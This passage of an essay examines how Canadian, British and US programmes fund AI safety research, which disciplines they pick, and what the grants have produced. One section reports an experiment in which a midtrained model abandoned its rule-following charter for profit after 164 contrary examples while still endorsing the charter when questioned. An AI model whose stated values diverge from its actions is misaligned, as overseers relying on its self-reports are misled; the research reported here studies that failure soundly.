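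So Canada began by building capacity in the field where it was already strongest, the opposite of what the invented ministry did. This was a sensible choice for a country with many machine-learning researchers.

Few social scientists took part until CIFAR reserved a funding call for them. CIFAR's *Catalyst Projects on Sociotechnical Considerations in AI Safety* (2025) required the lead researcher to have expertise in the social sciences or humanities and a faculty post at a Canadian university. CIFAR offered to introduce applicants to computer scientists and limited spending on compute to 20% of a project's costs, or $14,000 of a full year's grant.

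The scoring also favoured mixed teams. CIFAR gave 35% of the marks for potential impact on society, 25% for originality and significance, 15% each for the applicants' record and for feasibility, and 10% for having several disciplines on the team. A historian who applied alone and earned 90% of the marks on the first four criteria, but none on the fifth, would total 81. She would lose to a weaker proposal from a historian and a computer scientist that earned 80% on the first four and full marks on the fifth, for a total of 82. The rule wasn't decisive in practice, since the psychologist Michael Inzlicht won as the only named researcher on his project, which studies when an AI system's show of empathy leads people to trust its medical advice too much.

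CIFAR expected to fund up to six projects and funded eight. In its call for proposals, it had singled out "qualitative, interpretive, and humanistic disciplines" and suggested questions about the history of ideas of safety. Judging by the summaries in *CIFAR awards over $1M to support sociotechnical challenges in AI safety* (Davidson, 2026), four of the eight projects rely mainly on experiments or surveys with human participants, two rely mainly on economic theory, and none is mainly a work of history or philosophy. The project closest to the disciplines CIFAR had singled out is on Indigenous governance of AI and draws on the Haudenosaunee Great Law of Peace.

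One of the economics projects is about how to combine people's preferences, which ARIA's social scientists also study. Clemens Possnig of the University of Waterloo and his colleagues want to measure how strongly people hold their preferences, as well as how they rank the options. They plan to use methods such as quadratic voting, in which casting n votes on an issue uses n² credits. Someone with 100 credits could cast ten votes on one issue, or five votes on each of four issues. Measuring the strength of preferences can break a tie that rankings leave unresolved. People may still gain by misreporting what they want, which the team will also study.

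The four Canadian awards in the Alignment Project went to another mix of disciplines, and include projects based on game theory, statistics and simulated data from particle physics (Brooks, 2026, *CIFAR commits $1M to global AI safety initiative*). Canadian researchers applied to the UK's call, which covered eleven research areas, and the winners mostly work on theory.

Bei Jiang, a statistician at the University of Alberta, has one of these grants, and her subject shows why existing skills in other fields can be useful. She wants to measure failures too rare for ordinary tests. Suppose a model gives a dangerous answer to one prompt in a million. A developer who tries 100,000 random prompts has about a 90% chance of seeing no failure at all. Now suppose that all the dangerous answers come from one kind of prompt, which makes up one in 1,000 of the prompts people send. Within that kind, one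 answer in 1,000 is dangerous, so 100,000 tests of it would produce about 100 failures. The overall rate is then

1/1,000 × 1/1,000 = 1 in 1,000,000.

Statisticians have used this approach, and more elaborate versions of it, in other fields for decades. The figure it gives is too low if the model also fails on prompts that nobody thought to include in the group. According to Brooks, people who test language models still underuse such tools.

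The Canadian awards are the best evidence about this explanation. Canada's universities hardly changed between June 2025 and March 2026, yet the winners were mostly machine-learning researchers in one round, theorists in another and social scientists in a third. These differences fit the terms of each call better than they fit the national research base. The comparison is limited because the rounds were small and CIFAR could have planned the social-science call to correct an imbalance in the first round.

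CIFAR gave building national capacity as one reason for choosing outside disciplines, which gives the capacity explanation some support. It said it wanted to build on Canada's "existing strengths" in sociotechnical research and create a community of social scientists and humanists who work on AI safety. It also gave a scientific reason, that these disciplines offer an understanding of moral reasoning and institutions that matters for safe design. CIFAR's documents don't show which reason came first.

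### What Canada did next

Canada's new AI strategy, published in June 2026, gives the institute much more money. The strategy adds $50 million to track emerging risks, advance technical research and evaluate models, according to *Federation's response to Canada's new National AI Strategy* (Federation for the Humanities and Social Sciences). It also increases the number of AI Chairs from 130 to nearly 200. *National AI institutes get funding and talent boost from AI strategy* (McLauchlan, 2026) puts the total commitments to the three national institutes and the safety institute at over $200 million.

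Adding more Chairs would probably favour AI researchers if later rounds resemble the first. The Federation, which represents the disciplines in CIFAR's sociotechnical call, still welcomed the strategy for its attention to trust and talent.

Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada's *Canada and the United Kingdom Renew Their Partnership on Artificial Intelligence Security* (2026) reports that the two countries renewed their partnership in October 2026. In December Solomon gave the safety institute another $2 million for research on cyber defence, according to Global News' *AI minister says Canada urgently needs global safety board* (2026). He did so days after the government disclosed an AI-enabled attack on some of its own systems. The money is for a technical subject, and the timing suggests that events can influence the choice of research as much as long-term plans to build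 capacity.

### Joining another country's fund

A country can also build capacity by paying into a larger programme. Canada committed up to $1 million to the Alignment Project "specifically to support cutting-edge Canadian research", according to *Calls open for global AI alignment research initiative* (Davidson, 2025). Canadian researchers still had to compete in the UK's selection process, but the Canadian money would go to Canadians. The four grants cost $660,000 for the first year. If CIFAR extended all of them for a second year at the same rate, the total would be $1.32 million, more than the $1 million maximum.

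Australia joined the same coalition through its own AI Safety Institute, part of the Department of Industry, Science and Resources. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology announced this in February 2026 but did not state the amount or mention any condition that the money go to Australians. A country that joins in this way saves the cost of running its own competition but accepts a list of disciplines that another government drew up.

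Most of the evidence for the national-capacity explanation therefore comes from Canada. Funding calls from France, Germany, Japan, Singapore or South Korea would test it further, because those countries have different academic strengths. If each funder chose the disciplines its own universities were strong in, the explanation would be much more convincing.

### Who was allowed to apply

If mandates to build national capacity were the main reason programmes fund a wide range of disciplines, programmes closed to foreigners should fund the widest range. They can't bring in alignment specialists from abroad, so they have to recruit from other fields at home. The next table compares seven programmes. For AI Forge and the Challenge Fund, the right-hand column describes what the funder asked for, because neither had named its winners.

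| Programme | Who could apply | Range of disciplines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Safe Learning-Enabled Systems | US universities and non-profit research bodies | Narrow: mostly control engineering and formal methods |
| AI Forge | US universities, with a lead researcher who is a citizen or permanent resident | Narrow: mostly work on current models |
| CIFAR's sociotechnical call | Faculty at Canadian universities | Broad within the social sciences |
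| Systemic Safety Grants | UK organisations | Broad: about a third social science and law |
| Safeguarded AI | Anyone, with a preference for the UK | Mostly mathematics and formal methods, with a small social-science call |
| Challenge Fund | Universities and non-profit bodies in any country | Fairly narrow: mostly tools and tests for current models |
| The Alignment Project | Researchers in any country | Broad: eleven areas, from cryptography to cognitive science |

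The table shows no link between reserving a programme for domestic applicants and the range of disciplines it chose. Of the four reserved programmes, two were narrow and two were broad. Of the two that were fully open, one was narrow and one was broad. Seven programmes are too few to measure a small effect, but a strong one should be visible.

ARIA's rule falls between the two extremes. According to Innovate UK Business Connect's listing for the theory call, ARIA mainly wanted to fund people based in the UK, and applicants elsewhere had to say how they would contribute to the programme in the UK during the project. A theorist in Tallinn, for example, could perhaps promise to spend a month with a British team. ARIA could therefore fund specialists from abroad when it needed them, and it used that freedom to find more mathematicians instead of a wider range of disciplines.

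The Alignment Project is the hardest case to explain by a mandate to build national research capacity. Its winners are in eight countries and include economists at Yale and MIT, whose work does little directly for British universities. AISI attributed the range of fields to its "belief that alignment progress requires a multidisciplinary effort", a reason based on the research problem rather than on national capacity.

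In their department's announcement, British ministers described the project as "cementing the UK's position as a world leader" in AI research. A government can get that benefit by leading an international fund, even if foreigners do much of the work. But the UK could also have got it by leading a fund for machine-learning researchers alone, without economists or cognitive scientists.

A weaker version of the explanation fits the Alignment Project better. Alignment specialists may be scarce everywhere, which would give an international fund the same reason as the invented ministry to recruit from other fields. The new specialists wouldn't all have to live in the country that pays. But this version is no longer about national capacity, and it is hard to distinguish from the scientific argument for new ideas.

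### Reviewers, habits and ministers

Institutions can influence the choice of disciplines for reasons unrelated to capacity. For example, reviewers from established fields may prefer work that resembles their own. NSF matches reviewers to each proposal's fields, which protects unusual proposals from hostile reviewers from other fields but also tends to preserve the existing mix of fields among applicants.

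In Canada, a Research Council and outside experts scored the sociotechnical bids. CIFAR says the council draws on the three national AI institutes. Its co-directors are Nicolas Papernot, a computer scientist, and Catherine Régis, a law professor, and some of its members were recruited from "any discipline or sector". The reviewers are therefore partly documented, but any effect they have on the awards is conjecture, because funders don't publish rejected bids. AISI's programme funded economists although its advisory board has no professor of economics.

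CIFAR, which runs the grants, may have borrowed from its general scheme for machine-learning research, which the University of Guelph's *CIFAR AI Catalyst Grants* describes. In that scheme, at least two researchers from different Canadian institutions must apply together, one of them must hold a Canada CIFAR AI Chair, and CIFAR prefers teams whose members come from different disciplines. Six of the first ten AI safety projects named a single researcher, so CIFAR can't have required partners. But all ten had a Chair, so it may have carried over the reliance on Chairs, which would help to explain why machine-learning researchers dominated that round. The sociotechnical call gave marks for mixed teams, which CIFAR also prefers in the general scheme, so a little of the programme's breadth may come from how CIFAR gives out grants on any subject.

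This kind of inheritance could matter elsewhere too. NSF's computing directorate ran Safe Learning-Enabled Systems and mostly funded fields it already knew. But an engineering council helped run the Systemic Safety Grants, and social scientists still did well, so a funder's habits don't always determine which fields it funds.

Governments must also justify their spending to parliament. *Securing Canada's Global AI Advantage*, a government briefing note for a minister answering questions in the House of Commons, lists the $50 million for the safety institute among other AI spending. When explaining the funding in public, Solomon spoke of talent and economic growth, and the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, said people have to trust AI before the country can benefit from it.

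This pressure may change which disciplines get money, though that is conjecture. It might favour research whose benefits a minister can explain in one sentence. For instance, one of CIFAR's two largest awards funds a free tool to help courts spot fake evidence. *CIFAR launches new AI safety Networks to address synthetic evidence* (Brooks, 2025) quotes Maura Grossman, one of the project's leaders, saying that a person could go to jail or not depending on whether a video is real. The other award funds tests of whether language models wrongly treat Nigerian Pidgin as offensive. Both projects combine computer science with knowledge of the people affected, which a minister looking for visible benefits might want.

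But British ministers used much the same arguments about trust and jobs to justify a fund that pays for mathematical models of training and research on the economics of incentives, neither of which many voters would ask for. This kind of political pressure evidently leaves officials considerable freedom to choose disciplines, perhaps because a minister can defend almost any research project as an investment in talent.

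## What have these grants produced so far?

The grants have produced some mathematics, modelling software and at least one substantial experiment on open AI models. None of this would make a frontier model safe by itself, but the programmes are recent. NSF made its first Safe Learning-Enabled Systems awards in 2023, and some projects run until September 2027. ARIA's Safeguarded AI began in mid-2024. The UK's Department for Science, Innovation & Technology dates the first Alignment Project grants to 20 February 2026, so recipients have had less than eight months to use them.

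The safest way to link a result to a grant is through a paper's acknowledgements, because a matching subject is weak evidence that the grant funded the work. For example, *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* (2026) cites a paper by Dirk Bergemann and others on how to make AI agents honest and obedient when nobody knows their preferences or abilities. Bergemann's paper is close in subject to his Alignment Project grant, but he could have started the work before AISI paid for any of it. Many papers have several funders, so even an acknowledgement shows only that a grant helped.

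### How 164 examples changed a model's behaviour

*Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining* (Baines, Bostock and colleagues, 2026) acknowledges funding from the Alignment Project and Coefficient Giving. The paper tests alignment midtraining, a proposed answer to the basic problem that developers can't show a model every situation it will meet. In this method, developers have a model read many documents about how it should behave before they teach it to answer users. They hope it will learn principles that carry over to new situations.

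In the experiment, the model picked one of five ships for a trading run in a fictional shipping business. It could follow a charter of seven rules or choose the most profitable ship. One version of the model read 190 million tokens of text about dispatchers who follow the charter, and another read about dispatchers who maximise profit. Both then trained on 8,192 worked examples in which the two motives led to the same choice, so the examples didn't favour either motive. The researchers then tested both versions on cases where the motives conflicted.

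| Motive described in the documents | Choices that fit it | Choices that fit it if 2% of the examples favoured the other motive |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Follow the charter | 90% | 13% |
| Maximise profit | 92% | 46% |

Midtraining worked when nothing contradicted it, but 164 contrary examples were enough to reverse the preference. After seeing those examples, the charter-trained model still described and endorsed the charter in conversation about as often as before, so a developer who only interviewed it would have missed the change.

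In a second test, the researchers gave worked examples of five of the seven rules and checked whether the model also followed the other two. Midtraining raised compliance with those two from 19% to 53% in the largest model, but only from 26% to 37% in a smaller one. The benefit shrank when the researchers removed demonstrations of the two rules from the documents and left only descriptions.

The effect of midtraining also depended on the type of later training. It fell from 34% to 8% when the team used rewards instead of worked examples and the model didn't reason in writing. Models that did reason in writing sometimes quoted the charter but still chose profit.

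The experiment used much larger models than TrojAI did. The largest, GLM-4.5-Air, has about 110 billion parameters but is still some way behind frontier models. The team used a shortened version of the training that normally follows midtraining, and each task was a single choice in an invented world. Baines and colleagues also warn that AI companies may do midtraining differently. They conclude that the public evidence doesn't show that the method solves the core difficulties of alignment, but they do not claim that it fails when companies use it.

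This work is empirical machine learning, although the Alignment Project's agenda included a lot of theory. One paper is little evidence about the other grants, and teams can often test existing models faster than they can develop a new theory.

### Safety proofs that fit together

Matteo Capucci and David Jaz Myers both hold ARIA grants for theory. Their paper *Compositionality of Lyapunov functions via assume-guarantee reasoning* (2026) addresses a problem that grows with the size of a system. Engineers may be able to prove that each part is safe but find the whole too complicated to check. An established solution, assume-guarantee reasoning, gives each part a contract that states its assumptions, meaning the conditions it relies on, and its guarantees. DARPA's Assured Autonomy planned similar contracts. Engineers prove each contract separately, then check only that the guarantees match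 the assumptions wherever two parts meet.

Two voltage regulators in a row show how this works. Each second, a regulator keeps half of its previous error and adds a quarter of the error on the incoming line. If the incoming error never exceeds 10 volts and the first regulator starts within 5 volts of its target, it stays there, because

½ × 5 + ¼ × 10 = 5.

The second regulator has an incoming error of at most 5 volts. If it starts within 2.5 volts of its target, it also stays there, because

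½ × 2.5 + ¼ × 5 = 2.5.

Engineers can analyse the two machines separately because the first guarantees an error of at most 5 volts, the same limit assumed in the analysis of the second. If someone replaced the first regulator with one that had a guaranteed limit of 6 volts, the check would fail at the connection between the two machines, and the engineers would know where to look.

Capucci and Myers express this bookkeeping in category theory, so that the same rules cover ordinary machines, machines with random behaviour and systems described by differential equations. For systems described by differential equations, they use Lyapunov functions to show that a limited disturbance can push a system only a limited distance from rest. Another rule allows a safety certificate for a simple model to be applied to a more detailed system, if the model correctly summarises that system's behaviour.

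The result is purely theoretical. Capucci and Myers leave practical tools for later work, so it is still very far from being usable on a frontier model. Applying the rules to a chatbot would require specifying what it may assume about its prompts and what its answers guarantee, which nobody knows how to do in general.

The acknowledgements also suggest that ARIA's theorists work together. Capucci and Myers thank Mirco Giacobbe and David Corfield, who lead other projects in the programme. They also thank James Fairbanks, whom ARIA lists on Myers's team, for suggesting the task.

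The programme has also supported software. *safeguarded ai meeting* (2025), a blog post about a gathering of the programme's researchers, describes a demonstration of CatColab, a modelling tool based on category theory. The Topos Institute, whose UK branch gets most of its money from ARIA, makes CatColab. CatColab could help people write the world models in ARIA's plan, but finding and checking the proofs needs other tools.

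ARIA will judge its theorists by a larger output than individual papers, one "dissertation-length definition" of the programme's languages, which ARIA's *Funded projects* still describes as work to come. At the start, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI Programme Thesis* (2024) acknowledged the usual view that its goal, numerical safety guarantees for AI in use, was impossible or would take too long to be worthwhile. Neither the algebra nor CatColab tests that view yet, because neither provides such a guarantee for an AI system.

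### Results from NSF, and who evaluates them

Safe Learning-Enabled Systems has had the most time to produce papers and has almost certainly produced some, but its results are harder to connect to particular grants. Weiming Xiang's work on making networks easier to verify is one of the clearer cases, but his example network had only 200 artificial neurons, far fewer than GLM-4.5-Air has. The four-legged robot at Penn was still being planned when Mallon described it.

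NSF's grantees discussed their results at the February 2025 workshop, but its report, *Science of Safe AI*, mostly describes the field's unsolved problems. For instance, researchers often test vision systems by making small numerical changes to an image, although real cameras have to work in rain and fog. Formal verification is hard to scale and often can't handle properties that depend on meaning. Monitors can watch a system in use, but they often have no correct answer to compare its output with.

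This report came from people with a stake in the program, and ARIA likewise assessed its own work in its May 2026 thesis. Grantees also report to their funders. AISI, for example, expects its Challenge Fund projects to report progress against agreed measures. Such reports help a funder manage a grant, but they do not replace an evaluation by someone with nothing to gain from a good result.

A frank assessment can take years; TrojAI's final report appeared six years after work began. Of the civilian schemes, the Systemic Safety Grants should be ready to assess first, because AISI said the 20 projects would produce insights within 12 months.

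### Are researchers just relabelling old work?

Broad calls may mainly pay academics to continue their existing work and call it AI safety, and some facts are consistent with this. A control engineer could answer NSF's questions without changing research plans. Nikolai Matni told Penn's robotics laboratory that people were already doing versions of his project "ad hoc all over the place", although he was arguing for turning these scattered tricks into a method that anyone could use.

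To show that a researcher relabelled a project, a critic would have to compare the funded work with the researcher's earlier papers. The charge is fair if the problem, the method and the tests are all the same and only the introduction has changed. An abstract alone isn't enough to decide this. The one by Capucci and Myers never mentions AI, and assume-guarantee reasoning is decades old, so the paper could pass for ordinary mathematics. But they didn't present it as AI safety. ARIA asked for this kind of mathematics and supplied the connection to AI. The abstract by Baines and colleagues, by contrast, is entirely about alignment.

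Complexity theory offers a sharper test, because an old proof may not apply to a new problem. Some of the strongest known results about interactive proofs, in which a weak verifier questions a powerful prover, require the whole computation to be written as algebra. That fails if one step is to ask a person whether a summary is fair, since nobody can write the person's judgement as an equation. A result "relativizes" if it still holds when the computation includes black boxes like this one. *Efficient Scalable Oversight via Rewinding* (2026) reports that AISI's team made relativizing a condition of relevance to AI safety, so a theorist can't simply relabel any famous theorem as safety research.

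That paper also uses the fact that the verifier runs the AI system, so it can return the system to an earlier point and ask a different question. Older theory had no reason to consider this, since a verifier couldn't do it with a human prover. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026) looks for proofs that need only one AI system instead of two debaters. It relies on extra assumptions, such as that the task is robust, and leaves experiments for later. Whoever paid for these two papers, they show how redirecting an established method to a new problem changes the method but leaves it recognisable.

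Funders use the wording of their calls to try to prevent relabelling. AISI asked Challenge Fund applicants for research that "would not otherwise occur without this funding", and required Alignment Project bids to address one of its two main questions about misaligned systems. These safeguards are weak because any competent applicant can write a paragraph that satisfies them, and reviewers can't observe what the applicant would have done without the money.

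AISI could later check whether the grants changed what researchers work on by following the shortlisted teams it didn't fund as well as the winners. If the unfunded teams go back to their old subjects, the grants probably redirected the winners, but if they do much the same alignment research anyway, the grants changed little.

The best reply to the charge is that a broad call is meant to apply established methods to alignment. *The Alignment Project* seeks researchers "who may have never considered this topic before", according to its official listing. A statistician who has spent years estimating the chance of rare failures is useful because of that work, and her first paper on language models ought to resemble it. The reply fails only if the paper also addresses the same problem and uses the same evidence as her earlier work.

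### What happens to interdisciplinary bids

Research on grants in general suggests that proposals spanning several fields are less likely to be funded. Bromham, Dinnage and Hua (2016), in *Interdisciplinary research has consistently lower funding success*, analysed all 18,476 proposals to the Australian Research Council's Discovery Programme from 2010 to 2014. The study was unusual because it included rejected proposals, which most funders don't publish.

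Each applicant chose from 1,238 field codes and gave each chosen code a percentage. Bromham and colleagues arranged the codes in a tree, as biologists do with species, and calculated a distance D between 0 and 1. A project with one code scores 0. The score rises when the codes are further apart on the tree and have more equal shares, so a project by biologists and artists scores higher than one by biochemists and geneticists. The fitted chance of funding was

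1 ÷ (1 + e^(1.355 + 0.403 × D)),

which is about 20.5% for D = 0 and 14.7% for D = 1. Out of 1,000 proposals of each kind, that means about 205 successes against 147.

The pattern held across nearly all fields, and it remained when the researchers accounted for the applicant's institution and main field. Proposals with more lead investigators did slightly better, so large teams don't explain it. The study doesn't show whether reviewers were unfair or the broader proposals were weaker on average. In *Why are interdisciplinary research proposals less likely to be funded*, Bammer suspects the reviewers, because specialists may not know how to judge how a project combines its fields.

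The finding applies only partly to alignment grants. The Australian scheme funded basic research on any subject, whereas AISI asked for ideas from outside the field and helped shortlisted teams improve them. But AISI rejected most applications based on a short form, in which an unfamiliar combination of fields is hard to explain. A programme can also span several fields even if each project stays within one, for example by funding one project in economics and another in complexity theory.

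Bromham and colleagues studied who won funding and did not measure what the grants produced, but they cite earlier research with mixed findings. Projects that span several fields may publish less, partly because their members need time to learn each other's language. Some studies found that such projects had more long-term influence, while others found no benefit. A funder that counts papers after two years could therefore undervalue them.

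### Papers, people and methods that developers use

A funder could judge these programmes by how many papers they produce, how many researchers stay in the field, or how many of their methods AI developers adopt. Suppose a scheme pays ten economists, who publish 20 papers. Eight then return to studying auctions, but a company adopts a rule that one of those eight developed for deleting an AI agent's memory. The scheme did well on papers and badly on retention, and had one practical success.

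Real programmes also score differently depending on the measure. TrojAI produced many detectors, but few suit today's models. HACMS kept attackers out of a helicopter's computers, a result that wouldn't show up in a count of papers. The midtraining experiment might do the most good by persuading a company to stop relying on a method, which wouldn't show up in a count of adopted methods.

It is too early to measure retention, because the longer Alignment Project grants last until about 2028 and nobody can tell who has stayed until the funding ends. *The Alignment Project* says that AISI is unlikely to run a similar programme in 2026, so recipients who want to continue may need another funder.

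Adoption is also hard to measure, because companies reveal little about how they train their models. Baines and colleagues therefore had to base their experiment on what is publicly known about midtraining. A grant could change how a frontier model is trained without anyone outside the company finding out.
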